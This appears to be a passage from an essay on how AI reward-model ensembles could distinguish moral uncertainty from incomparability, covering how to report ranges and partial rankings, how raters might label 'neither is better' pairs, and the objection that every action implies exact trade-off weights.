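Anil is slightly better than Arun, but choosing between Anil and Bing is still hard, as the small-improvement test requires. Asha is so much better than Arun at teamwork that she beats Bing at every weight. The ensemble could also carry out the kind of commitment Chang describes. If the firm committed to productivity, the system could drop the models at 0.4 and 0.5, which would put Arun ahead of Bing.

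The range of permissible weights affects how often the system flags a pair. With weights from 0 to 1, it would flag every pair in which each candidate was better at something, while with only one reward model it would never flag any. A developer who wanted fewer interruptions could narrow the range until the flags stopped, so the people responsible for the decision should set the range.

The ensemble's disagreement also doesn't show whether its three weights are permissible trade-offs or guesses at one right weight. If they are guesses, each equally likely to be right, a system that maximizes expected value should choose Anil over Bing while the firm looks for the right weight, because Anil leads by 0.1 on average.

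The system should therefore record where each set of weights came from. If a panel agreed that all three sets were reasonable, disagreement between the reward models is evidence of incomparability. If three advisers each proposed a different set as the right one, the disagreement is evidence of doubt. If a developer trained the models on different samples of the same ratings, their disagreement may only mean that the samples were too small.

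The record can also cover cases that mix moral uncertainty with incomparability. A firm might be 70% confident that all three weights are permissible and 30% confident that 0.6 alone is right. The system should then report 30% confidence that Arun is better than Bing and 70% confidence that neither is better than the other.

### Reports that avoid false precision

A range such as "Arun's lead is between −0.8 and +0.8" is more informative than a single score, but the report must also explain why the weights differ, because the next step depends on it:

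| Grounds for the verdict | What to report | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| One weight is right, but nobody knows which | The range, the credence that each candidate is better, and what could settle it | Investigate, or choose by credence if time runs out |
| Several weights are permissible | The range, who accepted the weights, and that neither candidate is better | Let the committee commit, or pick |
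| The candidates tie at every permissible weight | That they are equal | Pick either |
| Nobody knows why the weights differ | The range, and that its meaning is unknown | Find out where the weights came from |

A model that gives advice in ordinary language can make the same distinctions. It could tell the student that it doesn't know which duty weighs more and name an argument that might settle the matter. Or it could tell him that both choices are reasonable and that small changes in his prospects wouldn't make either one better than the other.

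With more than two options, a partial ranking avoids inventing comparisons. Asha ranks above the other three candidates and Anil ranks above Arun, but Bing ranks neither above nor below Anil or Arun. Tiers would misrepresent this, because putting Bing in Anil's tier would imply that Bing is better than Arun, and putting Bing in Arun's tier would imply that Anil is better than Bing. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that a shared rank can also mix exact equals with items on a par. The model should therefore report results for pairs, with separate labels for "equal", "neither is better" and "unsure".

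### Can raters supply the labels?

To teach a model these distinctions, a developer would need labelled examples. The labels must describe pairs, as Laitinen and Sahlgren observe, because being on a par is a relation between two items and can't be worked out from a chain of comparisons. That could take a lot of data, since 1,000 candidates make 499,500 pairs.

Wang doubts that ordinary raters could apply an "incommensurable" label reliably, because distinguishing incomparability from both uncertainty and indifference takes careful conceptual work. Experts might manage it, but a small group of experts wouldn't represent the public and would lack democratic legitimacy. He adds that a model trained on the labels would only predict how people respond to hard choices, which is different from deliberating about them.

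Raters may not need the concept, though. A developer could ask them whether either answer is better, whether a slight improvement to one would make it better, and whether learning anything more would help them decide. The developer could then apply the "neither" label when a rater answers no to all three. Raters could still be wrong about whether there was more to learn, so the developer should test the questions on cases with stipulated rules before trusting them on moral ones.

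Raters also need to know in what respect to compare the responses. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability* suggests asking which response is better "with respect to benefiting humanity", so that raters consider both helpfulness and harmfulness without needing a common unit for them. The question would still need a "neither" option.

Giving a model more labels won't necessarily teach it when to use each one. The models that Dickerson and colleagues trained on people's kidney decisions learned to flip coins, but mostly in the wrong cases. A developer should therefore check which cases a trained model labels "neither", and whether it still chooses an option when one is clearly better.

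### Does every action reveal a trade-off?

The strongest objection to drawing this distinction is that it makes no practical difference. A hospital that sends a liver to one patient has in effect decided how much urgency counts relative to distance, whatever it believes about incomparability. A system must always do something, so on this view it may as well have exact weights.

A reader commenting on McCay's forum post *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* similarly argues that anyone who took incommensurability seriously would be paralysed, because every action has some chance of trading one incommensurable good for another. *Incomparability implies nihilism*, another forum post, extends the worry to acts as ordinary as calling your mother, since any act might affect goods that can't be compared.

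Incomparability leads to paralysis only if a person may not act until one option is better than the rest. A more sensible rule permits any option that no alternative beats. If the student goes to England, he shows that he didn't think going was worse, but not that he thought it was better. Another student in the same position could stay, and neither would be making a mistake. Incomparability also doesn't have to extend to every act. When the permissible weights cover a limited range, a large enough advantage still makes one option better, as Asha's does.

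The objection exposes a limit on this freedom. Suppose the firm chooses Anil, replaces him with Bing, and later replaces Bing with Arun. Neither replacement is worse than the person he replaces, but the firm ends up with Arun when it could have kept Anil, who is better. A system that makes many choices therefore has to remember earlier ones and avoid such sequences. One way to avoid them is to adopt fixed weights as a policy, which would make the system behave much as the objector recommends.

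A model should report the value of further inquiry separately. A model that is uncertain which option is better and one that judges the options incomparable may eventually take the same action, but only the uncertain one had good reason to seek a review first.

The comment's second, subtler argument is that even if you are nearly sure two options are incomparable, the small chance that one is better should decide between them, because incomparability gives you no reason to choose either. This is reasonable advice for the firm with 70% confidence in "neither" and 30% in Arun, since Arun might be the better choice and, on the firm's own view, can't be the worse one.

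Incomparability still matters, though. Suppose the firm were 99% confident that neither candidate was better and 1% confident that Arun was. It could still choose Arun on the basis of that 1%, but it shouldn't tell Bing that Arun was the better candidate, and it would rarely be worth investigating much further. Believing that the candidates are incomparable, the committee could also choose Bing without a serious risk of error.

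The objection is most convincing for a self-driving car that must choose a path in a fraction of a second with nobody to ask. Moral uncertainty and incomparability may lead to the same manoeuvre. The distinction would matter only afterwards, when the engineers decided whether to look for better weights or ask the public which of several reasonable policies to adopt.
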